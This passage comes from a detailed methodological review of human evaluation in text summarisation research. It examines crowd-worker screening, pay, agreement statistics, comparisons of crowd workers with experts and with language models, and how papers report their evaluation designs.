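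At the highest threshold, alpha is 0.754, well above that of the screened workers, but 12 of the 30 tasks have no answers left. Alpha can use only tasks answered by at least two workers. If the average of 1.2 workers per task refers to the other 18 tasks, at most four of them had a second worker, which is too few for the value to mean much.

The MACE figures also come from the same answers used to choose which workers to keep, so some of the rise in agreement is automatic. The screened workers qualified on earlier tasks, and their alpha of 0.534 comes from new answers, which makes it better evidence than an equally high figure after filtering.

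Screening beforehand also cost less. Zhang and colleagues report that the coverage task cost $27 per worker for the screened group, $31 for CloudResearch and $175 after MACE filtering at 0.5. The $27 can't include recruitment, because eight workers at that price come to $216 and the screening alone cost $514. With screening included, each completed task cost about $3.04, compared with $5.83 for each task kept after MACE filtering.

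The researchers also describe their pool as cheaper than CloudResearch. On these figures, it saves $4 per worker, or $32 per study, so a team would have to run about 16 studies of this size to earn back the $514.

### Whether the screened workers were right

To test correctness, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 questions from the coverage task and compared each group's median scores with the median scores of a group of experts. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation with the experts was 0.03 for the screened workers (95% interval −0.61 to 0.65), 0.10 for the MACE group and 0.08 for the CloudResearch workers, the last two with similarly wide intervals. For GPT-4, then a new language model, it was 0.83 (0.41 to 0.96), and scoring all 240 questions in the task with GPT-4 cost an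 estimated 32 cents.

The interval for the screened workers includes both strong agreement and strong disagreement with the experts. The trial therefore provides no evidence that these workers were right, even though they largely agreed with each other. It also doesn't show that they judged badly, or that screening failed to make them more accurate.

The correlation of 0.03 is also doubtful. Fifty independent questions would give it an interval of about −0.25 to 0.31, but the published interval is as wide as one from ten questions. The 50 questions came from only 30 tasks, so they weren't fully independent, but this explains only part of the difference. Recalculated from the median scores that Zhang and colleagues list for all 50 questions, the screened workers' correlation is about 0.33, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.55. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 0.84, almost exactly the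 published value, so the 0.03 may be a mistake, though a correlation of 0.33 would still be weak.

Some of the screened workers' answers are hard to defend. One machine summary repeated its reference, about two red panda cubs, almost word for word. When asked how much of the reference it covered, the experts gave it a 5 and the screened workers a 2. Another reference described a chief executive who rarely speaks to the press, and the machine summary read "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." When asked how much of this sentence could be found in the reference, the experts gave it a 1. The screened workers and the CloudResearch workers were recruited separately, but both gave it a 5, which looks like the wrong answer.

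The comparison concerns single questions. System-level scores from the same workers could still be sound unless errors like the last one were common.

### How selection produces agreement

Suppose 60 of 100 careful workers think a summary can capture the main point of an article without giving the background, and 40 think it can't. Two workers picked at random will agree about such a summary 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A researcher who shares the minority view writes the answer key and admits only the 40 who match it. Her workers now agree 100% of the time, as they would have if she had held the opposite view and admitted the other 60.

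If the question has a right answer and the researcher knows it, the same procedure selects accurate workers. Questions about grammar or faithfulness plausibly meet this condition. Questions about saliency are much less likely to, and Zhang and colleagues treat saliency as the most subjective of their six qualities. When three researchers did the endurance tasks, their alpha for saliency was 0.20, half that of the 12 workers. Skill at one task may also not carry over to another. The test asked for yes-or-no answers about a summary and its article, while the coverage task asked for graded comparisons of two summaries.

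A screening test made up of clear cases can still admit workers with unusual opinions about harder ones. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of labels for quotations, had 15 people label a set of quotes, then built its test from cases on which 13 or 14 of them had agreed. A worker who fails on cases this clear has probably misunderstood the task. The test assumes that the first 15 people were right.

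Evidence that workers answer correctly has to come from answers that were not used to select them. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in model judges, a separate and more experienced team re-annotated 210 randomly chosen items. The regular annotators matched this team's answers 91% of the time on average. The paper separately reports that all three regular annotators gave the same answer in 81% of cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a similar correctness check to their endurance stage.

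### Newer screening tests

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which compared human-written summaries with those of five language models, ran a much larger screening on Prolific. Candidates needed an approval rate of only 85%, but also a university education. They scored 20 sets of six summaries on four qualities. To pass, they needed scores that correlated with an expert's at 0.65 or higher on every quality. Of the 787 people who tried, 167 (21%) passed.

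In the main study, alpha was between 0.70 and 0.84 for every quality and dataset, far above what most evaluations of generated text achieve, but several steps raised it. Liu and colleagues reminded annotators of the guidelines whenever alpha fell below 0.70, and excluded those whose correlation with the others fell below 0.60. They calculated the published values after these exclusions. Each of the five datasets also had only one expert, so candidates qualified by scoring like that person. The study had no unscreened group for comparison, so it cannot isolate the effect of the test.

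Pass rates were also low in other studies, including on tasks unrelated to summaries. For *SimpleToM* (2024), which tests how well models reason about what people know, 19 of 100 Mechanical Turk workers gave acceptable answers about all five trial stories, based on an answer key that five of the researchers had agreed on. For *EgoNormia* (2025), a collection of questions about social norms, 33% of 350 Prolific workers passed. *RiskCueBench* (2026) set the strictest threshold, requiring more than 98% agreement with experts on the labels for 50 videos, and seven workers remained. If each video had one label, a single mistake would disqualify a worker.

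In summarisation, *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023) ran three rounds of faithfulness tests, excluded anyone whose answers did not agree closely enough with the researchers' own, and ended up with 16 workers. Lee and colleagues admitted only workers who correctly answered all ten questions on an English comprehension test.

Other researchers train people who fail instead of dropping them. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how natural model answers sound in 47 languages, gave more training to annotators who scored below 80% on a practice test. This keeps more people in the study, though they still have to learn the researchers' standard.

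A screening test doesn't need an answer key when the aim is to record differing opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes collecting people's preferences between model answers. Annotators first completed ten training tasks, during which the researchers used attention tests and judged the quality of the reasons people gave for their choices, so an annotator with unusual preferences could pass by explaining them well. The researchers removed more than 350 annotators for repeatedly failing such checks.

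### Who pays for the screening

Zhang and colleagues paid $1 for the qualification stage, which they calculated as $2 an hour, implying about half an hour of work. The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, so this rate is hard to reconcile with their statement that all their experiments followed fair wage standards. The endurance stage paid $7.50 an hour, but 174 of the 200 workers never reached it. The researchers rejected no one's work, so failing the test did not lower a worker's approval rate.

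Low pay also partly explains why the screening looked cheap. At the minimum wage, paying 200 people for half an hour's work would have cost $1,015 with the platform's fees, instead of $280. The total would have risen from $514 to about $1,250, or $104 for each of the 12 workers.

Workers do much of their qualification work before they see the study. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, found that 5,000 approved tasks was a common requirement. Workers on Reddit reported needing a median of 2.25 months to reach it, which he estimated at almost 200 hours of work. This work was poorly paid because many better-paying requesters admitted only workers who had already reached such a threshold. At the same pace, the 1,000 approved tasks that Zhang and colleagues required would take about 39 hours.

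Some workers may not have been free to refuse these terms. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that she had "no meaningful choice". She joined the platform in 2015 because an illness meant that she had to work from home.

Kummerfeld also tested whether the thresholds improve the quality of the work. He gave two language tasks to workers with different records, in 15 groups of 12 to 15 people per task. The first task was to find every mention of two given entities in a document, and the second was to rate how positive or negative short texts were. Workers with approval rates below 99% did consistently worse on both. The effect of experience was less clear. Among workers with rates of at least 99%, those with more approved tasks did better on the first task, but on the second the least and most experienced did better than those in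 between. He concluded that requesters could lower the threshold to 2,500 approved tasks without much loss of quality. The groups were small, so the exact number is uncertain.

Kummerfeld preferred a short paid task open to nearly everyone, followed by the real study for those who did it well. Zhang and colleagues used much the same structure but kept the entry requirements. Kummerfeld objected to screening questions at the start of a task when workers who fail them aren't paid, and warned that selecting workers by their answers can bias the sample for subjective questions.

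A long screening test can also take more work than the main evaluation. If all 787 candidates finished the test set by Liu and colleagues, they scored 15,740 sets of summaries in total, compared with 5,460 in the main evaluation. About four fifths of that work came from people who were not admitted to the study. The researchers describe their annotators' compensation as appropriate but give no rate in their ethics statement.

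## Crowd workers compared with experts and laboratory participants

Zhang and colleagues compared their screened workers with experts on only 50 questions, too few to show whether the workers judged well. Larger experiments that gave the same texts to crowd workers and to people with more training had seemingly contradictory results. One found no correlation between the judgments of crowd workers and experts, while another found that crowd workers judged much like laboratory participants.

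### A simple baseline that workers ranked first

Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, used summaries from the 2009 Text Analysis Conference, a contest in which each system wrote a 100-word summary of ten news articles on each of 44 topics. The contest's experts had scored every summary from 1 to 10 for overall quality and linguistic quality. Gillick and Liu picked eight systems, which had produced 352 summaries, and had two Mechanical Turk workers score each summary on the same scales, plus one for content. The workers read two reference summaries instead of the articles. Workers needed a 96% approval rate, and the researchers rejected tasks finished in under 25 seconds, nearly 30% of the work.

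System F was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Experts and crowd workers both gave it the highest score for linguistic quality. The experts ranked it sixth for overall quality, but the workers ranked it first.

| Average score | Experts, linguistic | Experts, overall | Workers, linguistic | Workers, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5.64 | 5.16 | 7.27 | 7.03 |
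| System F (baseline) | 6.70 | 3.64 | 7.78 | 7.06 |
| System H | 5.23 | 3.20 | 6.06 | 5.75 |

Gillick and Liu conclude that workers are unlikely to reproduce the experts' ranking, but this conclusion depends heavily on system F. Spearman's correlation between the two overall rankings is 0.62 with all eight systems and 0.96 without F, because the rankings then differ only in the order of two nearly tied systems. Still, a researcher who relied on these workers would have believed that F, which copies a few sentences, was better than every real summariser.

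The experts' two scores differ by more than a point for only two systems, F and H, and the workers misranked both. They ranked H last for linguistic quality, whereas the experts ranked it fourth. The workers' two averages never differ by more than 0.72, which suggests that they based both scores on one general impression. Asking the narrower question of how good the content was helped somewhat, since the workers ranked F only fourth on it. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a similar finding by Clark and colleagues, that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge a text's form more than its content.

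The workers were also inconsistent. Two workers who scored the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average for overall quality. The experts were sometimes inconsistent too. The contest included 226 pairs of identical summaries, and the same expert gave both copies the same overall score in only 53% of pairs. The two scores never differed by more than two points.

Differences between workers explained 44% of the variation in their scores, compared with 28% for the experts. This comparison exaggerates how much the workers differed. Each worker did about five tasks, so there must have been nearly 140 workers. The analysis used one rating for each of the 352 summaries. If 100 workers gave those ratings, differences between them would explain about 28% of the variation by chance, even if they all judged alike.

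### No correlation with the experts in SummEval

For *SummEval*, Fabbri and colleagues had five crowd workers and three experts score each of 1,600 summaries. Two of the experts had written academic papers on summarisation, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it. The correlation between the two groups' average scores for each summary was close to zero.

Careless clicking can't easily explain this, because the crowd workers agreed with each other fairly well. Their alpha was 0.49, higher than the experts' 0.41 in the first round. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of *k* ratings from the reliability *r* of one:

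*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

By this formula, the average of five crowd ratings has a reliability of about 0.83, and the average of three first-round expert ratings about 0.68. If both groups had measured the same thing, their averages should have correlated at roughly √(0.83 × 0.68) = 0.75. This estimate is rough because alpha covers all four qualities together, but the crowd workers had apparently agreed on something the experts did not value.

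One reference summary about a footballer ends with an instruction to click for the latest Manchester United news. The experts gave it 2.3 for relevance, while the crowd workers gave it 4.4. As in Gillick and Liu's study, the workers tended to give a summary similar scores for every quality.

Fabbri and colleagues also cite Owczarzak and colleagues, who found that inconsistent annotators disturbed the ranking of individual summaries but not the ranking of systems. This is limited reassurance, because differences between systems also make their summaries differ. If the workers had clearly recognised the better systems, the correlation over all summaries should have been above zero.

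### English teachers and Mechanical Turk workers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, took 200 story prompts from Reddit, each with a story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, an early language model. They cut the stories to at most 150 words. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The workers, all from English-speaking countries, had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%. Every experiment used new workers, and the researchers repeated the one with human stories on three days. Three English teachers rated all the human stories and, a week later, all the GPT-2 stories, without knowing that a machine had written them.

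| | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, stories shown separately | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers, stories shown side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, stories shown separately | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

When workers saw one story at a time, the results varied between days. They rated the human stories significantly more coherent than GPT-2's on the first and third days but not on the second, and significantly more relevant on the first and second but not on the third. The workers could therefore tell the two apart to some extent, but a researcher who ran the study only once could have concluded either that they could or that they couldn't. The variation may come from the workers rather than the day, because each day had different workers and a few of them did more than half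 of the tasks. The significance tests also treated all the ratings as independent, so some of the significant differences may be false positives.

When workers saw both stories at once, the gap between their ratings of human and GPT-2 stories grew to about two thirds of the teachers' gap for coherence, relevance and likability. Neither workers nor teachers found a significant difference in grammar, which is plausible because GPT-2 usually wrote grammatical sentences.

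Karpinska and colleagues attribute the improvement to calibration, reasoning that workers who see only incoherent stories become more generous. But in the new design the same people also rated both kinds of story, which removes differences in strictness between groups. The teachers rated both kinds too. They also rated 400 stories each and said they needed 10 to 20 to settle into the scale, while most workers rated only one or two. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of being a teacher. Having one group of workers rate many stories of both kinds, one at a time, would help separate these explanations.

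Inattention accounts for some of the difference between the crowd workers' and teachers' ratings. Mechanical Turk recorded one worker as taking 360 seconds per story, but the times between that worker's submissions averaged 22 seconds. The researchers excluded workers whose median time was below 40 seconds, which removed 42% of the ratings on average. On the second day, this raised the coherence score for human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' score of 4.38. Requiring a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks barely reduced the share of fast work.

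The teachers did not agree well on single stories either, with an alpha for coherence of 0.14 for human stories and 0.17 for GPT-2's, so their clear verdict came from averages over 200 stories. Three certified teachers hired through the freelance platform Upwork confirmed it. The original teachers cost $187.50 per 200 stories, only 30% more than the $144 for Mechanical Turk workers.

### Twenty-four ratings per summary

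Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021), in *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization*, studied 50 German summaries of posts from a telecommunications company's customer forum. Crowd workers had made the summaries by copying three to five sentences from the posts. For each summary, 24 crowd workers, 24 laboratory participants and two experts scored nine qualities on the same five-point scale. In total, 46 crowd workers and 71 laboratory participants took part.

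The crowd workers had to pass a German test and then rate four sample summaries, two very good and two very bad. To pass this second test, their ratings had to be close enough to those of the researchers' linguists, and 98 of 150 candidates succeeded. The laboratory participants took no such test, but they were native speakers and could ask an instructor questions.

Average scores from the crowd and the laboratory correlated very strongly for every quality except the usefulness of the original posts. Both groups' correlations with the experts were lower but still moderate to very strong. Working at home on a crowdsourcing platform therefore did not seem to make the judgements worse, at least for workers who had passed the tests.

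Averages of 12 workers' ratings were much more consistent than averages of three. Iskender and colleagues repeatedly drew three of their 24 new ratings at random and compared the averages with those from an earlier set, which had three workers per summary. The correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.75. When they instead split the 24 ratings into two groups of 12, the average correlation between the groups for overall quality was 0.87.

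They report that eight to ten workers per summary matched the laboratory results, but they give no calculation and later recommend "around ten or more". The Spearman–Brown formula supports a number in this range. A reliability of 0.87 for 12 workers implies about 0.63 for three, 0.82 for eight and 0.85 for ten, so using more than ten workers would add little reliability.

This advice applies to scoring single summaries, not to ranking systems. High correlations were easier to reach with this sample because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of summaries from ten quality levels, from very bad to very good. Summaries from several good modern systems would be harder to tell apart.

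In a second comparison, ten crowd workers and the two experts scored 27 summaries by TextRank, a program that selects sentences from a text. The workers gave significantly lower scores than the experts on five of the nine qualities, and some complained that the summaries sounded robotic. Karpinska and colleagues' workers had rated machine text higher than the teachers did, so crowd workers do not have a consistent bias for or against it.

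Iskender and colleagues also checked how well automatic metrics matched each group's scores for these 27 summaries. They found no significant differences between the groups and concluded that crowd workers could replace experts in testing metrics. The sample is too small to support this conclusion. ROUGE-2, for example, correlated with overall quality at 0.68 for experts and 0.53 for workers, and a real difference of that size could easily go undetected with only 27 summaries.

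### What "expert standard" means

The experts in the German study were two master's students in linguistics. They first rated the 50 summaries separately, and their kappa for overall quality was only 0.228. They then met to discuss each disagreement and could change their scores. Kappa was then 0.637. Fabbri and colleagues' experts also revised their scores after seeing one another's.

| Experts and texts | Coefficient | Before revision | After revision |
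|---|---|---|---|
| Fabbri and colleagues, news summaries | Alpha, all qualities | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Iskender and colleagues, summaries made by people | Kappa, overall quality | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Iskender and colleagues, TextRank summaries | Kappa, overall quality | −0.04 | 0.72 |

The second figure in each row measures only how far the experts resolved their disagreements. If one student was more persuasive or more stubborn, the final scores may mostly reflect that student's taste. The "expert standard" in these studies is therefore the negotiated opinion of two or three people, and a crowd worker who disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong.

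Discussion can still make scores more accurate. Two of the teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study met to reconsider 60 stories on which they had disagreed. Some of their earlier ratings were honest mistakes. Other disagreements arose because one teacher had missed a cultural reference, or because they had different views on whether slang counts as bad grammar. They reached agreement on about 80% of the stories.

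Two pairs of experts could discuss the same summaries separately to test whether discussion produces more than a compromise specific to each pair. Similar scores from both pairs would be a reason to trust the expert standard more. Iskender and colleagues recommend such discussions for all expert evaluations, but they had only one pair and could not make this comparison.

### Asking workers to check small facts

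Gillick and Liu suggested in 2010 that workers might do better with the Pyramid method, which breaks reference summaries into pieces of information and counts how many appear in a new summary. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids* (2019) adapted this method for crowd workers. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) refined it further with atomic content units, each containing one small fact and just enough context to understand it.

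The procedure has three steps:

1. A researcher breaks the reference summary into facts. "A palace guard slipped on a manhole cover on Thursday" might become "A palace guard slipped", "The guard slipped on a manhole cover" and "The guard slipped on Thursday".
2. Crowd workers see the facts, the reference and a system's summary, and mark each fact as present or absent. For the test collections, three workers judged every summary.
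3. The summary's score is the share of facts that are present. If it mentions the guard and the manhole cover but not the day, it scores 2/3, or 0.67.

Long summaries contain more facts simply because they have more room, so Liu and colleagues also calculate a normalised score. They multiply the original score by

e^min(0, (1 − *L*/*R*)/*a*)

where *L* and *R* are the lengths of the summary and the reference in words, and *a* sets the strength of the penalty. They used *a* = 2 for CNN/DailyMail. A summary half as long again as its reference keeps 78% of its score, so 0.67 becomes 0.52.

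Crowd workers checked summaries from 28 systems for individual facts from the reference, producing about 22,000 summary scores with an alpha of 0.76. On 100 articles, workers from the same pool also scored summaries from 1 to 5 in three other ways. Alpha was 0.22 when they judged a summary against the article, 0.27 when they compared it with the reference and 0.35 when they saw only the summary. All the workers had passed a qualification test and met strict requirements for past work, so checking for facts was used alongside screening. But because the pool was the same, screening can't explain the rise from 0.27 to 0.76, which came from breaking the comparison with the reference into small questions.

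Workers also rated summaries from 12 systems on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores from workers who saw the article correlated at 0.93 with scores from workers who did not, so reading the article hardly affected which systems workers preferred. Scores from workers who saw the article also correlated at 0.88 with the average length of the systems' summaries, so workers seem to have liked longer summaries. The normalised fact scores had almost no correlation (−0.09) with the ratings based on the article.

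The choice of evaluation method can reverse a result. In a comparison of four systems, the language model GPT-3 came first when workers judged summaries against the article and last when they counted how many of the reference summary's facts each one contained. Neither ranking is definitive. Counting facts measures how closely a summary follows the reference, and many CNN/DailyMail references are poor. It also ignores coherence, so a summary could contain every fact in a muddled order and still get full marks.

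Some of the subjectivity moves to whoever writes the facts. Liu and colleagues wrote all the facts themselves in about 150 hours, with one person per reference. They reason that this treats all systems alike because every system's summary is checked against the same list.

### Crowd workers, doctoral students and language models

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared crowd workers with researchers and language models on text coding, which means sorting existing texts into categories. They did not study the evaluation of generated text. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text contained negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers, all doctoral students, coded the texts themselves without training or discussion. Thirteen language models followed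 the same instructions, and 165 crowd workers each coded 20 texts from one study.

In the seven studies where the students agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but one of the models agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44. In both groups of studies, crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did. Crowd workers also disagreed with each other more about texts the students had disagreed about.

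The students had written the instructions with help from a language model, GPT-5.5, and this may have given both the students and the models an advantage over the workers. The students' labels also don't prove what the right answer is, especially where the students agreed so poorly. The comparison is at most indirect evidence about generated text, because a rule for recognising negative campaigning is much easier to write down than a rule for coherence.

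The study is more directly useful on the effect of instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases for one question, the students' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The students may have remembered the texts from the first round of coding, but most of the recent models also came closer to the students' answers, which the students' memory can't explain. Clearer written rules can apparently achieve some of what experts achieve through discussion, and researchers can give those rules to crowd workers too.

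### Why the studies reach different results

| Study | Crowd ratings per text | Screening | Level of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillick and Liu | 2 | Approval rate, minimum time | Systems | Similar overall ranking except for one baseline |
| Fabbri and colleagues | 5 | Past work, country | Single summaries | No correlation with experts |
| Karpinska and colleagues | 3 | Past work, country | Human and GPT-2 averages | Unstable when separate, clear side by side |
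| Iskender and colleagues | 24 | Language test, trial task | Single summaries | Moderate to very strong correlation with experts |

The number of workers explains only part of this. Three ratings are too few to score a single summary reliably, but the five in *SummEval* should have produced a clear correlation if workers and experts had understood the task the same way.

Screening probably matters more. Only Iskender and colleagues screened workers with a test of judging summaries, while the other three studies relied mainly on workers' past records. That test may explain part of their good result, because it selected people who scored like the researchers' linguists. However, the four test summaries were either very good or very bad, so the test probably excluded more people who had not understood the task than people with unusual tastes.

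The quality being judged also matters. Workers did worst when they had to separate how well a text reads from what it contains, as with Gillick and Liu's baseline. Comparing averages over many texts hides random errors but does not remove a shared preference for smooth or long summaries. No experiment has varied screening, the number of workers and the quality judged while holding the texts constant, so it remains uncertain how much each contributes to the conflicting results.

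Researchers can check how their workers judge by mixing in summaries that experts have already scored, as Gillick and Liu recommend. These should include texts that read well but leave out the main point, because workers and experts differ most on those. Iskender and colleagues add that the right judges depend on the intended readers, so a summariser for the general public needs the opinions of ordinary readers. This applies to clarity and usefulness, but a summary's faithfulness to the article does not depend on who reads it.

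## What summarisation papers report about their human evaluations

Screening, the number of workers and the wording of the questions can all change the result of a human evaluation, so readers need to know these details. Several teams have gone through large numbers of summarisation papers to count how many report them. The counts are often low, although researchers may have taken a step without reporting it.

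### How a survey of papers works

Steen and Markert collected the 176 summarisation papers published from 2017 to 2019 in seven computational linguistics conferences and journals. They kept the 105 that introduced a new system for summarising whole texts. They excluded 27 papers about condensing single sentences or writing headlines, 10 with input or output other than text, and 34 that introduced no system, such as evaluation studies. Researchers who specialise in evaluation probably document their methods better than most, so the results apply only to people who build summarisers.

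Someone then codes each paper by reading it and filling in a form. The form for *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which covers research on language technology from 2018 to 2025, has five options for where the annotators came from: crowdsourcing, the authors, another group, a mixture, or "not reported", which is the default. If a coder overlooks the sentence that gives this information, the entry wrongly stays "not reported". If coders miss a tenth of the details that papers report, a true reporting rate of 40% will appear as 36%. Errors in the other direction are less likely, because a coder has to find a statement before recording it.

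Details of human evaluations are easy to miss, even for specialists. Lee and colleagues describe the attention checks for *UniSumEval* in an appendix, and Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also describe most of the quality control in their Prolific study in an appendix. Iskender and colleagues wrote that Gillick and Liu had not reported the number of crowd workers per summary, but Gillick and Liu did report that they used two.

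Coding papers for a review is also a kind of annotation, and coders can disagree. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Considerations in Text Summarization Research*, reviewed 333 papers in three rounds. Two authors coded each of the first 60 papers, and the team revised the form to resolve disagreements. One author coded each of the next 131, and seven paid graduate students coded the remaining 142 in video sessions, with an author present to answer questions. The researchers still warn that the coders followed the guidelines differently. Steen and Markert had one author code the papers and discussed the difficult ones together. They also published a spreadsheet of their entries for every study, so anyone can check them.

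Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found 12 that reported agreement. That is 7% of all the papers, 27% of the 44 in which people judged long summaries, and 36% of the 33 that mention several annotators per summary. The last figure is the fairest, since agreement can't be measured with only one annotator per summary, though some of the other 11 papers with human judgements may have used several annotators without saying so.

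The share of papers that report an optional step, such as measuring agreement or planting attention checks, is a minimum for the share of researchers who took it, because some may have taken the step without reporting it. If 30% of papers report agreement, for example, it could be that 30% of teams measured it and all of them reported it, or that 60% measured it and half of them reported it. Every study has some number of annotators, by contrast, so a paper that doesn't give the number has left it out.

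### New systems from 2017 to 2019

Of the 105 papers that Steen and Markert kept, 58 (55%) contained a new comparison of systems by human annotators. Some papers had more than one, for instance on different collections of texts, which brought the total to 95 studies.

Of the 58 papers, 32 did not report the total number of annotators. The total was missing from 61% of the individual studies. Studies reported other details more often. Only one omitted the number of articles, and 28 omitted the number of judgements per summary.

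Steen and Markert also checked whether a reader could reconstruct the full design, meaning how many annotators took part and who judged which summaries. This was possible for 26 of the 95 studies (27%), including 6 of the 49 that used crowd workers (12%) and 20 of the other 46 (43%). Those 46 include studies annotated by students, experts or the papers' own authors, but also studies that did not report how they recruited annotators, so more than 49 studies may have used crowd workers.

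In almost all of the fully described studies, a few annotators judged everything. That design is easy to describe, but it also carries the highest risk of type I errors. Of the 37 studies with a known total number of annotators, 25 had five or fewer. At least 11 of the 37 didn't explain how the annotators divided the work.

Of the 95 studies, 47 had no statistical analysis. Another 34 used a t-test or ANOVA, a related test for comparing several averages. Neither test accounts for annotators' preferences. Four studies claimed a significant result without naming the test.

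### Papers from 2022

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, who had crowd workers check summaries for small facts, added a short survey to the same paper. They coded 55 summarisation papers from three conferences in 2022, using questions adapted from an earlier survey by Gehrmann and colleagues. Of these, 39 (71%) included a human evaluation:

- 27 reported a significance test, but none reported a power analysis.
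- 12 gave a value for agreement, and 9 of the 12 named the coefficient.
- 4 released the judgements.

An agreement value is almost useless unless the paper names the coefficient, because 0.5 can be a respectable kappa or a poor percentage agreement. Readers could therefore interpret the agreement in only 9 of the 39 papers (23%).

Two of the paper's percentages don't match its counts. It gives 28% for agreement, but 12 of 39 is 31%. It also gives 97% for the 37 papers with some information about the participants, but 37 of 39 is 95%. The percentages would be right for 11 and 38 papers, a difference of one paper each, so the mistakes may be in the counts rather than the percentages.

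More importantly, the researchers don't explain how they selected the 55 papers. Liu, Cao and colleagues found 333 summarisation papers from 2020 to 2022 in a larger archive, an average of 111 a year, so the 55 may be only some of that year's papers.

The coders found the number of participants in 35 of the 39 papers (90%), but Liu, Fabbri and colleagues do not specify whether this means the total or the number per summary. Steen and Markert had earlier found the total number of annotators in 39% of studies and the number per summary in 71%. If the coders accepted statements such as "three annotators per summary", the difference in definition could account for much of the apparent improvement in reporting.

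### Long summaries

Krishna and colleagues chose papers by the collections of texts that the researchers had used. They listed eight collections whose summaries average at least 150 words, then took every paper from June 2018 to September 2022 that had tested a summariser on at least one of them. In 101 of the 162 papers there was no human evaluation, and in another 17 people had judged only short summaries. This leaves 44. (The text of the paper puts the number without human evaluation of long summaries at 119, one more than its table does.)

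Of the 44 papers in the survey, 12 reported agreement, 12 included some statistical analysis, 9 showed the instructions or the interface, and 2 released the raw judgements. Only 9 used Mechanical Turk workers, while 13 used graduate students or other researchers and another 11 gave no details about the annotators, so the survey provides little evidence about crowdsourcing in particular.

Krishna and colleagues ran into the lack of published data themselves when they needed existing scores for summaries from two collections for an experiment. SQuALITY, a collection of summarised science fiction stories, had released its judgements, so they reused those. For PubMed, a collection of biomedical articles, none of the papers with human evaluations had released any. They wrote to the papers' authors, who replied that they had lost access to the data or could not share it for compliance reasons,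 though two teams sent a few examples. Krishna and colleagues then hired three freelancers at $20 an hour to score new summaries.

The experiment shows why readers need to know the annotators' instructions before comparing agreement between papers. Some annotators gave each of 120 summaries a single score for faithfulness, while others judged whether the source text supported each clause. On a 100-point scale, the scores that different annotators gave the same summary had an average standard deviation of 14.0 with the first method and 7.8 with the second. The clause method may not have produced better judgements, because averaging many yes-or-no answers makes scores steadier anyway.

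Readers also need to know who the annotators were. Krishna and colleagues tested candidates on clauses from story summaries, after altering half of the clauses to make them false. Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates above 90% classified 62% of the clauses correctly, not much better than guessing. Freelancers with professional writing experience classified 90% correctly. In the 11 papers without any details, the annotators could have resembled either group.

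### Comparing the three surveys

| | Steen and Markert | Liu, Fabbri and colleagues | Krishna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | New systems, 2017–2019 | Selected papers, 2022 | Long summaries, 2018–2022 |
| Human evaluation | 58 of 105 papers (55%) | 39 of 55 papers (71%) | 44 of 162 papers (27%) |
| Number of annotators | 37 of 95 studies (39%), total | 35 of 39 papers (90%), undefined | Not counted |
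| Full design | 26 of 95 studies (27%); crowdsourced: 6 of 49 (12%) | Not counted | Not counted |
| Agreement value | Not counted | 12 of 39 papers (31%) | 12 of 44 papers (27%) |
| Statistical analysis | 48 of 95 studies (51%) | 27 of 39 papers (69%) | 12 of 44 papers (27%) |
| Instructions or interface | Not counted | Not counted separately | 9 of 44 papers (20%) |
| Raw judgements released | Not counted | 4 of 39 papers (10%) | 2 of 44 papers (5%) |
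| Attention checks | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

The two figures for agreement are close, and with so few papers even a larger gap could be due to chance. If the papers were random samples, the 95% intervals would be 19% to 46% for the 2022 papers and 16% to 42% for those on long summaries. Combining the columns would not give a better estimate, because the surveys cover overlapping periods and some papers probably appear in two of them.

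Two broader reviews also contain such counts, but these are harder to interpret. Liu, Cao and colleagues found that 194 of their 333 papers mentioned human annotators. Coders could write down any weakness they noticed, and they noted problems with the human evaluation in 47 papers. In 22 of these it was unclear who the evaluators were, in 11 the qualities being evaluated were not clearly defined, and in 9 the procedure was vague, for instance about whether annotators saw the source text. The share of papers that failed to describe their evaluators could be higher than 22 of 194 (11%), because the form did not require coders to check this every time. Krishna and colleagues checked every paper and found no details in 25%.

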